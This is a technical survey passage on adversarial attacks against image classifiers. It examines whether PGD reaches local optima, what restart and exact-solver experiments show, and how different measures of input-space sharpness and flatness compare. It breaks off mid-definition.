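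*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) relates a positive gap to the search path, using a one-dimensional input. If every step goes in the same direction and the steps add up to more than ε, the run ends at the edge and the gap is zero. A positive gap therefore means the slope changed sign during the run. The same reasoning applies to each pixel value under ℓ∞, except that the steps must add up to 2ε because a random start may lie at the opposite edge.

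### Endpoints at corners

Perturbation values whose slopes keep the same sign throughout a long run end at −ε or ε. If every value ends at one of these limits, the endpoint is a corner of the ℓ∞ ball. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) argue that corner endpoints should be expected. They describe each PGD step as solving a linear program with the current gradient as the objective, and a linear function on a box always has a maximum at a corner.

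The argument is exact only for a linear loss, so Moon and colleagues also checked it by experiment. They ran PGD to convergence against an adversarially trained wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 8/255, and plotted the distribution of the resulting changes. Most were at −8/255 or +8/255, and they report similar results on ImageNet.

Sign steps of ε/4 would put a value at −ε or ε about two ninths of the time even if its slope had a random sign at every step. A clear majority of values at these limits therefore suggests that slopes mostly keep their sign. Even so, the whole endpoint may not be an exact corner. If 5% of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image stayed inside their limits, the endpoint would lie on a face of the ball with about 150 dimensions.

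Moon and colleagues then searched the corners directly, without gradients. Their local search flips individual values from −ε to ε, or back, as long as this raises the loss. The result is a local optimum in a different sense from PGD's. No single flip improves it, even though a flip changes a value by 2ε, but several small changes together might. On 100 random images, the search reached slightly higher losses than PGD.

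### Why a run stops improving

A loss curve can be flat at the end of a run in four situations, which have different remedies. The gap distinguishes only one of them from the other three.

| Situation | First-order gap | What would raise the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Local maximum | zero | no small allowed move |
| Saddle | zero | a small move in a direction where the loss curves upward |
| Oscillation | above zero | shorter steps |
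| Stall | zero or nearly zero | a different loss, or a better estimate of the slope |

At a saddle, the loss is at a maximum in some directions and a minimum in others. For example, the loss δ₁² − δ₂² has a saddle at the origin. A search that starts with δ₁ = 0 climbs to the origin and stays there, while any other start eventually moves away along δ₁. A long run from a random start is therefore unlikely to end at a saddle, though a short run may stop near one.

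Oscillation occurs when a fixed step keeps jumping across a peak, as in the earlier example with a peak at 0.013 and a step of 0.01. If the attack loss in that example is −k(δ − 0.013)²/2 and the budget is 0.03, the gap at δ = 0.02 is 0.00035k. The loss still to be gained is only 0.0000245k, about a fourteenth of the gap. An endpoint with a visible gap may therefore still have a loss close to the maximum.

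In a stalled run, the gradient carries too little information to guide the search. One cause is the vanishing cross-entropy gradient. Another is a defence that rounds each pixel value to one of 16 levels before classifying the image. The loss then changes only when a value crosses from one level to the next, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD returns the perturbation it started from. A nonzero gradient can also mislead the search if the model adds new random noise at every evaluation, because the noise changes the gradient from one step to the next and the steps partly cancel.

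The gap is at most 2ε‖∇L‖1, so it vanishes when the gradient does, and an attacker cannot use it to detect a stall. The attacker must instead check for one by other methods, such as rescaling the logits, changing the loss, or estimating slopes from the loss values at nearby points.

### A hundred thousand restarts

Mądry and colleagues studied the maxima of the attack loss by restarting PGD from uniformly random points in the ℓ∞ ball. They first ran PGD 20 times on each of several images. The loss rose in much the same way in every run and levelled off after a few steps. They then ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images, continuing every run until the loss stopped rising.

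For each image, the final losses from different runs formed a narrow cluster with no extreme outliers. This held for both ordinary networks and adversarially trained ones, whose losses were much lower. The endpoints were still distinct. The angle between two of them was usually close to 90°, and their ℓ2 distance was close to that between two random points in the ball. The loss was lower between them, so they didn't lie on a single plateau.

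Two perturbations at a right angle have almost nothing in common. If two corners agreed in sign on 60% of their values, the angle between them would be about 78°. On a linear model every restart would end at the same corner, so the loss must be far from linear across the ball. Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that pointed against the gradient at the clean image.

The distances between endpoints suggest that they are not at corners. In the CIFAR-10 ball, two random points are about 1.4 apart in ℓ2 distance, and two random corners are about 2.5 apart. If two endpoints are 1.4 apart and their perturbations are at right angles, each perturbation changes the pixel values by only about 0.58ε (root mean square), far below the limit of ε.

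Some of the distance between endpoints may come from the random starting points rather than from separate peaks, because PGD does not move a pixel whose gradient is zero. In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", the first layer of the robust MNIST network uses only three of its 32 filters, and each of the three acts as a threshold on brightness. Changing a pixel has no effect while it stays below the threshold, so PGD leaves it where it started.

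The restarts do limit how common better maxima can be. A maximum's basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. If a basin filled more than 0.003% of the ball, 100,000 random starts would have at least a 95% chance of hitting it. The restarts could easily miss smaller basins, and the test covered only ten images.

Restarts can still help when the losses from different runs cluster narrowly. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, taking the best of 20 runs instead of one lowered accuracy by 2.8 points with 40 steps and 2.5 points with 100. When the loss is close to the level at which the label flips, small differences between runs determine whether an attack succeeds.

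### The first-order conjecture

From these experiments, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients of the loss will find significantly better maxima than PGD. If so, a network that withstands PGD would withstand every first-order attack. They compared this kind of robustness to cryptography, which protects only against adversaries with limited computing power. They accepted that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist, but expected gradient methods to have trouble finding them.

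Some later results support the conjecture. The search over corners by Moon and colleagues, which doesn't use gradients, improved on PGD's loss only slightly. Auto-PGD also had only a small average advantage over fixed-step PGD on cross-entropy.

However, the loss can level off well below the highest value that gradient-based attacks can reach. On MNIST, Croce and Hein found that plain PGD ended at significantly lower losses than Auto-PGD or PGD with momentum. The plateau that Mądry and colleagues observed may therefore be partly due to the step rule.

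The larger gains from replacing cross-entropy with another loss don't formally contradict the conjecture, because it compares maxima of the same loss. But the practical conclusion that a network which withstands PGD withstands all first-order attacks is false if "PGD" means a run on cross-entropy alone. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduces a white-box attack that looks for the nearest misclassified image instead of the highest loss, and reports results comparable to or better than those of established attacks.

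PGD fails most seriously when gradients are misleading. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) re-examined published defences under the conditions in which their inventors had claimed security, and found the original evaluations inadequate. It broke seven defences accepted at ICLR 2018, according to *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017). The ℓ∞ attacks that broke them were forms of PGD, run for between 100 and 10,000 iterations, as needed for convergence. PGD can therefore be a strong attack when its gradients are informative, but a failed run is weak evidence that a model is robust.

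### Comparison with exact solvers

For small networks, a solver can find misclassified images that PGD missed. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) uses one on networks made of linear layers and ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's input keeps the same sign throughout the ball, the unit is linear there. The solver gives every other unit a yes-or-no variable for whether its input is positive, then searches the combinations, ruling out most of them without checking each one. With enough time, it either finds a misclassified image in the ball or proves that none exists.

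One MNIST network had 4,804 ReLU units, but on average only about 121 could change sign within a ball of radius 0.1. The solver needed 3.5 seconds per image. The table lists the five MNIST cases that the solver settled completely. The last column gives the share of vulnerable images on which PGD failed, excluding images that the network misclassified without an attack.

| MNIST network and ℓ∞ budget | Clean error | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images missed by PGD |
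|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Fully connected, 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Convolutional, 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Convolutional, 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Convolutional, 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

On a larger CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, PGD gave an error of 76.52%, and the solver bounded the exact value between 77.29% and 77.60%. By the same calculation, PGD missed between 18% and 23% of the vulnerable images.

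The misses were concentrated on images whose nearest misclassified point lay close to the edge of the ball. The paper attributes this to basin size. A PGD run succeeds only if it starts in the basin of a misclassified point, and these basins tend to be small when few points in the ball are misclassified. The paper adds that a network could look robust to PGD only because training had pushed its adversarial examples out to distances just below ε.

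These figures don't directly measure how far the endpoints were from the highest loss, because the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy may still be classified correctly. Suppose one perturbation leaves the correct class with probability 0.30 and spreads the rest evenly over nine wrong classes. The loss is 1.20 and the label is right. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.45 and a single wrong class 0.50, so the label is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An attacker maximising cross-entropy would choose the first. This mismatch between loss and label may explain some of the misses. The networks are also unusual, since all the convolutional ones and the CIFAR-10 network were trained with methods designed to make robustness provable.

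Carlini and colleagues compared a gradient attack with exact optima in the minimum-distance problem, where the attacker looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 24 units, using ten images and nine wrong labels for each. They then used an exact solver, Reluplex, to search for smaller changes. Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 ℓ∞ cases on the ordinary network and 81 on an adversarially trained copy. The exact optima were on average about 12% closer to the original image than the attack's results.

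Carlini and colleagues take this as support for the conjecture, because an attack within 12% of the optimum is nearly as good as possible. Yet in many cases the exact optimum was 30% or 40% closer, which they attribute to gradient search settling in a local optimum. When the search began with a small step from the original image towards the exact optimum, it found that optimum. Random first steps didn't help much. This weakens any inference from clustered restarts, since random starts can give similar results and all miss a better solution that gradient search could reach from a different starting point.

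### What theory guarantees

*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) proves that projected gradient steps reach a local maximum in one simple setting. The network has a single hidden layer of m units with a smooth activation and randomly initialized, untrained weights. The attack loss is the squared error, which must stay away from zero throughout the ball, and the attack has an ℓ2 budget of ε. If m is at least of order d^(5/2) and ε and the step size η are small enough, then with high probability the search comes within a distance of order √η of a local maximum after a number of steps of order 1/η². If the step size shrinks suitably, the search converges to the maximum.

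In the proof, the search starts inside the ball, where the gradient doesn't vanish, so each step raises the loss by an amount of order η until the search reaches the surface. There, only the gradient's component along the surface can still raise the loss. Deng and colleagues show that this component is large except near points where the gradient and δ lie on the same line. Near those points, the loss along the surface curves the same way in every direction, so each of them is a maximum or a minimum, not a saddle. They also show that the search stays away from the minima. Below a certain ε, the surface has only one maximum, and the search finds the highest loss in the ball.

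The theorem's assumptions differ greatly from the conditions of the attacks that researchers run. For CIFAR-10, d^(5/2) is about 520 million hidden units before any constant factor. The theorem also assumes untrained weights and steps that follow the gradient rather than its sign. On MNIST with a convolutional network, Deng and colleagues found that PGD had much more trouble leaving the lowest points of the loss after many epochs of adversarial training. This agrees with the larger gaps that Wang and colleagues measured late in training.

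### What "local optimum" can mean in practice

For a trained network, "local optimum" usually means a perturbation at which further PGD steps stopped raising the loss. To support the stricter meaning, a researcher can continue the run with shorter steps and check that the stationarity gap approaches zero while the gradient stays informative. If the endpoint is exactly at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, the loss is smooth there, and every component of the gradient points out of the ball, then the endpoint is a local maximum. Elsewhere, random moves around the endpoint can reveal a saddle but can't rule one out, because the directions that raise the loss may be rare among thousands of dimensions.

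Kim and colleagues join pairs of endpoints by paths, and the restart experiments make it plausible that the two endpoints in each pair are distinct. It is less certain that they are optima in the strict sense, because the runs used a fixed step size. Even an exact local maximum may have a loss well below the highest in the ball, and the loss may keep rising just outside the ball.

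## What "sharp" means for an adversarial example

Researchers use several measures of how quickly the attack loss falls around an endpoint, and these can disagree about which of two endpoints is sharper. Below, a = x + δ is the perturbed image, L(a) is its attack loss, and n is a small move away from a, with the model held fixed.

### Measures of input-space sharpness

The worst drop is the largest fall in the attack loss within a radius ξ:

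drop(ξ) = L(a) − min over ‖n‖ ≤ ξ of L(a + n).

*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that raises the lowest attack loss near the adversarial example a. This lowest loss equals L(a) minus the worst drop, so a high L(a) can make up for a large drop.

The largest gradient norm within the radius is

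G(ξ) = max over ‖n‖ ≤ ξ of ‖∇L(a + n)‖2.

The maximum is taken over a neighbourhood because the gradient at the top of a smooth peak is zero, however narrow the peak is. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this measure as a penalty in its attack.

Other measures use random noise instead of the worst move. The mean drop is L(a) minus the average of L(a + n) over random n, and the standard deviation measures how much L(a + n) varies across draws. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024) look for regions where the average loss is high and the standard deviation is low.

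Curvature describes the loss in an infinitely small neighbourhood. The Hessian ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixel values, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along its eigenvectors. At a peak the loss curves downward, so the natural measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of −∇²L(a). Studies of robustness usually report the largest eigenvalue of +∇²L at clean images instead, where a large value means the loss curves upward. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) penalises large Hessian eigenvalues to make networks more robust.

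### Two peaks

Consider an attack loss that depends on a single input value:

L(x) = 3exp(−x²/0.02) + 2exp(−(x−5)²/2).

It has a tall, narrow peak at 0 and a low, broad peak at 5. The table uses a radius of 0.1 and noise drawn uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1.

| Measure | Narrow peak at 0 | Broad peak at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient at the peak | 0 | 0 |
| Curvature | 300 | 2 |
| Worst drop | 1.18 | 0.01 |
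| Largest gradient | 18.2 | 0.20 |
| Mean drop | 0.43 | 0.003 |
| Standard deviation | 0.36 | 0.003 |

Every sharpness measure here except the gradient at the peak rates the narrow peak as about 90 to 150 times sharper than the broad one. Which peak an attacker should prefer depends on how large a neighbourhood matters. Within a radius of 0.05 around the narrow peak, the loss never falls below 2.65, so the narrow peak is better at that radius. Within 0.1, the loss around the narrow peak falls to 1.82, while the loss around the broad peak stays above 1.99. An attack that maximises the lowest nearby loss switches from the narrow peak to the broad one at a radius of about 0.09.

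At large radii the measures no longer describe the width of a peak. Within a radius of 3, the worst drops are 3.00 and 1.98, almost the full heights of the peaks. Within a radius of 5, the largest gradient is 18.2 for both peaks, because the neighbourhood of the broad peak includes the steep side of the narrow one.

### A corner of the ball

The measures differ more at the edge of the ε-ball. In the linear example, the gradient of the attack loss is (−2, 3, −6) and the ℓ∞ endpoint is the corner (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1). All second derivatives are zero, so the endpoint is perfectly flat by curvature. But moving every coordinate inward by 0.02 lowers the attack loss by 0.02 × 11 = 0.22, about half its value of 0.45.

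The drop at a corner is proportional to the radius, while the drop at a smooth peak is proportional to the radius squared when the radius is small. Which drop is larger can therefore depend on the radius. Within 0.02, the loss falls by 0.22 at the corner and by only 0.06 at the narrow peak. Within 0.1, it falls by 1.10 at the corner and by 1.18 at the narrow peak.

The result also depends on whether the neighbourhood can extend outside the ε-ball. Suppose a researcher adds uniform noise between −0.02 and 0.02 to each value at the corner. Outward moves raise the loss as much as inward moves lower it, so the mean drop is zero. If the noise can only point inward, the mean drop is 0.11. The worst drop is 0.22 in both cases.

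Attacks designed to find flat maxima often use neighbourhoods larger than the ball. With a budget of ε = 16/255, Qin and colleagues use an ℓ∞ radius of 12/255 or 16/255, Qiu and colleagues use 2ε, and Ge and colleagues use 3ε. At an ℓ∞ corner, uniform noise between −3ε and 3ε puts about two thirds of the pixel values outside the ball. If the loss keeps rising outside the ball, many points in such a neighbourhood have higher loss than the endpoint.

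### Norm and scale

A radius means little without its norm. At the corner in the linear example, a radius of 0.02 gives a worst drop of 0.22 under ℓ∞, 0.14 under ℓ2 and 0.12 under ℓ1. The differences grow with the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, the ℓ∞ drop would be √3,072, or about 55, times the ℓ2 drop at the same radius if all the slopes had the same size.

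Worst-case and random measures of sharpness also differ more in high dimensions, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel, as in the earlier comparison with FGSM. On a linear loss for CIFAR-10 images, a random move typically changes the loss by about 1/55 of the largest drop that a move of the same ℓ2 length can cause.

Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies every measure by ten, so values from different losses are not comparable. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the gradient is 255 times smaller and the curvature 65,025 times smaller, even though the model and image are the same. The worst drop stays the same if the radius is rescaled too.

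How much flatter one attack's endpoints appear than another's can depend heavily on the measure, even on the same images. Qiu and colleagues computed the standard deviation and the loss slope (the average of |L(a + n) − L(a)|/‖n‖2 over random n) for nine attacks on ResNet-50. The slope was 86% lower for their own attack than for MI-FGSM, but the standard deviation was only 4% lower.

### Networks made of linear pieces

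A network built from linear layers and ReLU units divides the space of images into regions. Inside each region, the logits are linear functions of the pixel values. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derived the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss there:

∇²L = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ.

Each column of W is the gradient of one logit, p is the vector of class probabilities, and diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of those probabilities. The middle factor comes from the softmax. The layers before the softmax affect the curvature only through W and p.

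This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so inside a region the cross-entropy never curves downward. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) and *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) also proved this. An untargeted cross-entropy attack on such a network therefore cannot end at a rounded peak like the two above. If an ℓ∞ endpoint is a local maximum inside a region, every pixel value that could still move both up and down must have no effect on the loss nearby. If the local maximum is not inside a region, it lies on a kink, a border between regions where the slope jumps.

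The choice of attack loss affects whether rounded peaks are possible inside a region. The negative cross-entropy that a targeted attack maximises never curves upward there, so it can have rounded peaks. The Carlini–Wagner loss is linear inside a region as long as the same wrong class has the highest score.

With two classes, let w be the difference between the two logit gradients and p the probability of the correct class. The cross-entropy then has gradient norm (1 − p)‖w‖2 and largest curvature p(1 − p)‖w‖2². At p = 0.5 these are 0.5‖w‖2 and 0.25‖w‖2². At p = 0.01, where the attack has clearly succeeded, they are 0.99‖w‖2 and about 0.01‖w‖2². Within one region, the more successful attack ends at a point with nearly twice the slope and about one twenty-fifth of the curvature.

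The exact Hessian leaves out the kinks. For the loss L(x) = −k|x|, the second derivative is zero everywhere except at the peak, where it does not exist. In practice, researchers often estimate curvature from the change in the gradient over a short step h:

(∇L(x + h) − ∇L(x))/h.

If the step crosses the kink, the estimate is −2k/h, whose magnitude grows without limit as h shrinks. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* uses this kind of estimate and notes that h controls the scale of the measurement. A curvature reported for a ReLU network is therefore incomplete without the step size.

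Networks with smooth activation functions have another source of curvature. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows that, for a two-layer network, the input Hessian depends directly on the second derivative of the activation function. Vision transformers, including the one Kim and colleagues attack on ImageNet, are not piecewise linear either, so rounded peaks are possible there.

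### Moving the weights instead of the image

In research on training, a sharp minimum is usually sharp with respect to the network's weights rather than the input image. *Gradient Norm Aware Minimization Seeks First-Order Flatness and Improves Generalization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the training data fixed and measures how much the training loss can rise, and how large its gradient can become, within a radius ρ in weight space. The aim is to find weights that also work well on new data. The formulas resemble those for images, but they concern a model's loss over a whole dataset and don't directly describe the loss around one perturbed image.

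*HERO* (2021) makes the same distinction. Its training method penalises the eigenvalues of the Hessian with respect to the weights, so that the network tolerates small changes to them, whereas the curvature regularisation described above penalises the eigenvalues of the Hessian with respect to the input.

Yao and colleagues computed both kinds of curvature for networks they had trained on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes (the number of images per training step). The table gives the largest eigenvalues on unperturbed training images for two of their architectures, C1 and C2.

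| Network and batch size | With respect to the weights | With respect to the input |
|---|---|---|
| C1, 16 | 0.64 | 2.69 |
| C1, 128 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| C1, 2,048 | 80.18 | 5.18 |
| C2, 256 | 0.62 | 12.10 |
| C2, 2,048 | 4.30 | 0.145 |

Sharpness in weight space and sharpness in input space can change very differently as batch size grows, so one is a poor substitute for the other. For C1, the weight-space value rose 125-fold between the smallest and largest batch, while the input-space value fell at first and ended at about twice its starting level. For C2, the weight-space value rose sevenfold, while the input-space value fell by a factor of more than 80.

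The usual explanation of poor transfer nevertheless connects the two. Qin and colleagues argue that at a sharp optimum in input space, a slight change to the surrogate's parameters can greatly weaken the attack. This holds if the change to the model acts like a shift of the image. If a new model moves both peaks in the example sideways by 0.1, the loss falls by 1.18 at the old narrow peak and by 0.01 at the old broad one. If the new model instead lowers the loss by 1 everywhere, it falls equally at both points.

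### Deceptive flatness

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, use "deceptive flatness" for a flat patch of the loss with steep loss around it. They adapt the two weight-space measures to images. For a loss that the attacker maximises, their definitions become

Ψ₀(a) = max over a′ within ξ of a of (L(a) − L(a′)),

Ψ₁(a) = ξ · max over a′ within ξ of a of ‖∇L(a′)‖2.

The zeroth-order measure Ψ₀ is the worst drop. The first-order measure Ψ₁ is the largest gradient norm multiplied by the radius ξ, which gives it the same units as Ψ₀. At a smooth peak with curvature λ, Ψ₀ is about λξ²/2 and Ψ₁ is about λξ² when ξ is small. At the broad peak in the example, with ξ = 0.1, Ψ₀ is 0.01 and Ψ₁ is 0.02.

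An endpoint can look flat up close but be sharp over a larger radius. Suppose the attack loss is 3 up to a distance of 0.08 from the endpoint, then falls linearly to zero at 0.1. The curvature at the endpoint is zero, so by that measure it is flatter than the broad peak. Ψ₀ and Ψ₁ are also zero within a radius of 0.05. Within 0.1, Ψ₀ is 3 and Ψ₁ is 0.1 × 150 = 15, so the endpoint is very sharp by both measures.

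The 2025 paper argues that an attack based on Ψ₀ can get stuck when its radius or steps are too small, and that one based on Ψ₁ can accept a region that only appears to be a flat maximum. It therefore uses a weighted sum of Ψ₀ and Ψ₁, an idea from *Flatness-Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2023), which combines them in weight space.

It is not clear from the definitions why summing Ψ₀ and Ψ₁ should help. In their 2023 paper on weights, Zhang and colleagues prove that the first-order measure is never smaller than the zeroth-order one. The same argument works for images if the neighbourhood is an ℓ2 ball. A small Ψ₁ then guarantees a small Ψ₀, so adding Ψ₀ cannot reveal a steep drop that an exact Ψ₁ would miss.

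An attack can still miss the drop if its radius is too small or its estimate of the maximum is poor. Ge and colleagues say that computing the largest gradient in the neighbourhood is impractical, so their attack samples points at random. In the example with a radius of 0.1, a random point has a four in five chance of having zero gradient.

The guarantee also fails if the norms do not match. The proof in the 2025 paper assumes that the move has an ℓ2 norm of at most ξ, but the noise changes each pixel value independently by up to ξ. For the 299 × 299 colour images in the experiments, such noise has a typical ℓ2 norm of 299ξ. The inequality fails even in the three-value linear example, where an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02 gives Ψ₀ = 0.22 at the corner but Ψ₁ = 0.02 × 7 = 0.14. Replacing the gradient's ℓ2 norm with its ℓ1 norm, the dual of ℓ∞, raises Ψ₁ to 0.22 and restores the inequality.

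The paper suggests that deceptive patches may come from unstable training of the surrogate or from saturation of the loss. Softmax saturation is an unlikely cause for an untargeted cross-entropy attack, because it flattens the loss where the attack loss is low. Computing the worst drop in loss at several radii can reveal such a patch. In the example, the worst drop at the patch stays at zero up to a radius of 0.08 and reaches 3 at 0.1, while at the broad peak it grows smoothly and is only 0.01 at that radius.

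## How good the evidence is that PGD endpoints are sharp

Most of the evidence that PGD endpoints are sharp comes from loss plots for a few images. A 2025 study tracked curvature along PGD runs and found that the runs end in flat regions. Both findings can be true because they concern different properties of the loss.

### Where the claim comes from

Kim and colleagues say that PGD tends to converge to sharp maxima, citing Qin and colleagues. Qin and colleagues make the weaker claim that when PGD stops at a sharp optimum, a slight change in the surrogate's parameters can greatly weaken the attack. They do not estimate how often PGD stops at such a point. They illustrate the idea with a schematic curve over a single input value, with one narrow and one wide optimum.

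Qin and colleagues start from an older explanation, that iterated attacks transfer poorly because they overfit the surrogate, much as a model can overfit its training data. But overfitting does not require a sharp optimum. A perturbation could sit at a flat maximum and still transfer badly if it exploited a peculiarity of the surrogate that covers a wide region of image space.

### Loss plots around endpoints

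Qin and colleagues also plotted the loss around real adversarial examples. They attacked ResNet-50 with iterated FGSM and three stronger attacks, each with and without their own addition, which steers the search towards flat regions. From each finished example a, they moved a distance r along a random direction u of ℓ2 length 1 and recorded

f(r) = L(a + r·u) − L(a).

They averaged the result over 20 random directions. For all four attacks, the examples lay in flatter regions with the addition than without it.

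This comparison shows that an attack designed to find flat regions finds flatter ones than attacks that ignore flatness. It does not show how sharp the ordinary endpoints are, and the paper does not report how many images the curves represent. The runs used 400 steps of a fixed size, 2/255, with a budget of 16/255, so some pixels may have been jumping back and forth across their best values. Two of the three stronger attacks randomly resize and pad the image before classifying it, and the plotted loss includes this transformation, so their curves describe the surrogate and the transformation together.

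Ge and colleagues drew two-dimensional loss surfaces by moving each example along two random directions. They show seven images, all attacked on Inception-v3. Three of these, all in the appendix, are images on which their attack transferred and the baseline attacks did not. Their experiments compare the attack with MI-FGSM and four later attacks, but not with plain PGD. The surfaces are flatter for their attack, but seven images, three of them selected by outcome, cannot show what is typical.

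*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) has a similar figure, which compares nine attacks on ResNet-50 along two random directions. In all three papers, the attack that the paper proposes has the flattest plot.

### What a random direction can miss

The images that Ge and colleagues used have 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 pixel values. In a space with so many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√268,203, or 1/518. This affects the plots in three ways.

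First, averaging over random directions almost removes the effect of the slope. On a linear loss, a random move changes the loss about 1/518 as much as an equally long move along the gradient, compared with 1/55 on CIFAR-10. Random directions go uphill as often as downhill, so averaging over 20 of them reduces the change to roughly 1/2,300 of that from the gradient move.

Second, f(r) reflects curvature averaged over all directions. For short moves on a smooth loss, its expected value is r²/2 times the average eigenvalue of the Hessian. Suppose the loss curves downward with an eigenvalue of −1,000 in one direction and is straight in all others. A move of 0.1 in that direction lowers the loss by 5, while a random move of the same length lowers it by about 0.00002 on average.

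Third, random moves take the example farther from the clean image. If every pixel value has changed by the full 16/255, the example is at an ℓ2 distance of 32.5 from the clean image. A random move of length 10 increases this distance to about 34.0. It also pushes about half of the pixel values beyond their limits, so the plot mostly shows the loss outside the ε-ball.

A visible fall in the loss on a random-direction plot is good evidence that the loss falls in many directions. A level plot is weak evidence of flatness, because the loss may still fall steeply in a few directions that random sampling almost never finds.

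Averages can also hide changes in the loss because rises and drops cancel. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by averaging the absolute change, |L(a + n) − L(a)|, over random moves n. At the corner in the linear example, uniform noise gave a mean drop of zero and the worst drop was 0.22, while the average absolute change is 0.067. However, this measure also counts rises in the attack loss as sharpness, although they don't harm the attacker.

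### A fall that every successful attack shares

At a radius equal to the budget, every attack that greatly raises the loss ends at a sharp point. The clean image x is never farther than ε from the endpoint a, so the worst drop within that radius satisfies

drop(ε) ≥ L(a) − L(x).

If the loss is 0.05 on the clean image and 8 at the endpoint, it can fall by at least 7.95 within the radius. The same reasoning applies to an example made by FGSM or by an attack that seeks flat regions. PGD's guaranteed drop is usually larger than FGSM's simply because PGD reaches a higher loss.

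The inequality does not determine how the loss changes at smaller radii. The loss might rise steadily all the way to the endpoint, or rise over the first half of the distance and then level off. To show that PGD endpoints are unusually sharp, a researcher would have to compare endpoints of similar loss at radii well below ε.

### Photographs and noise

Some indirect evidence comes from *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016). Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial images, photographed the prints and gave the photographs to a classifier. They measured the destruction rate, the share of adversarial images that were no longer misclassified after printing and photographing. The rate was higher for iterated FGSM than for one-step FGSM. The researchers suggest that the iterated attack makes subtler changes, which the process destroys more easily.

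Sharp endpoints could produce this result. Iterated examples usually start with a higher loss, and if these did, their loss had further to fall before the correct label returned. But printing and photographing an image changes its colours, sharpness and alignment, so the new image may be far outside any small neighbourhood of the old one. Blurring removes fine patterns whatever the shape of the loss around them. The iterated perturbations may also have been smaller overall, which also complicated the comparison of transfer rates.

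Adding random noise until the correct label returns is a simpler test, but it measures the distance to the decision boundary, which depends on the size of the wrong class's lead over the correct class as well as on how steeply that lead falls. Suppose the lead is 10 logits at one endpoint and shrinks by 50 per unit of distance. At another endpoint, the lead is 0.1 logits and shrinks by 1 per unit. The first endpoint is fifty times steeper, but the image must move 0.2 units to recover its label, compared with 0.1 for the second.

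### Curvature with respect to the image

The Hessian of the loss with respect to the pixel values (the input Hessian), computed at the endpoint, would measure curvature there directly. Existing work on the input Hessian mostly concerns clean images or differences between networks. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* found that adversarial training greatly reduces curvature around clean images, making the loss more nearly linear. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) links a network's loss under attack to the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, for networks along a path between an ordinary and an adversarially trained one.

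Neither result shows whether a particular endpoint is sharp. If adversarial training makes the loss nearly linear throughout the ball, ℓ∞ endpoints will tend to be corners, where the loss has almost no curvature but still falls in proportion to the distance moved inward. Adversarial training should make this fall smaller, because it lowers the loss at the endpoints.

Cost does not explain the lack of measurements. For networks made of linear pieces, the formula that Singla and colleagues derived gives the trace of the input Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues, from the class probabilities p_j and the gradients of the logits z_j:

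tr(∇²L) = Σ p_j‖∇z_j‖² − ‖Σ p_j∇z_j‖².

A ten-class network therefore needs only ten gradients per image, and a ten-by-ten matrix built from those gradients gives every nonzero eigenvalue. Because of the kinks, a researcher would also have to measure how much the loss drops over short distances.

With 1,000 classes, estimating the largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes less compute. Ge and colleagues ran ten steps of iterated FGSM on 1,000 images in 52 seconds, or 470 seconds with an added term that needs one such product per step. Each product thus took about 42 seconds for all 1,000 images, so 20 products would take about 14 minutes on the same graphics card.

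### Endpoints in flat regions

The strongest evidence against sharp endpoints comes from Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*. They tracked relative sharpness while PGD changed an image. It rose until the image reached the decision boundary, then fell to nearly zero, although the attack loss stayed high. They use "uncanny valley" for the flat region beyond the boundary, where the model is confident and wrong.

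Relative sharpness describes the network's last set of weights. The earlier layers turn the image x into a list of features φ(x), and the weight matrix w turns these features into logits. The definition is

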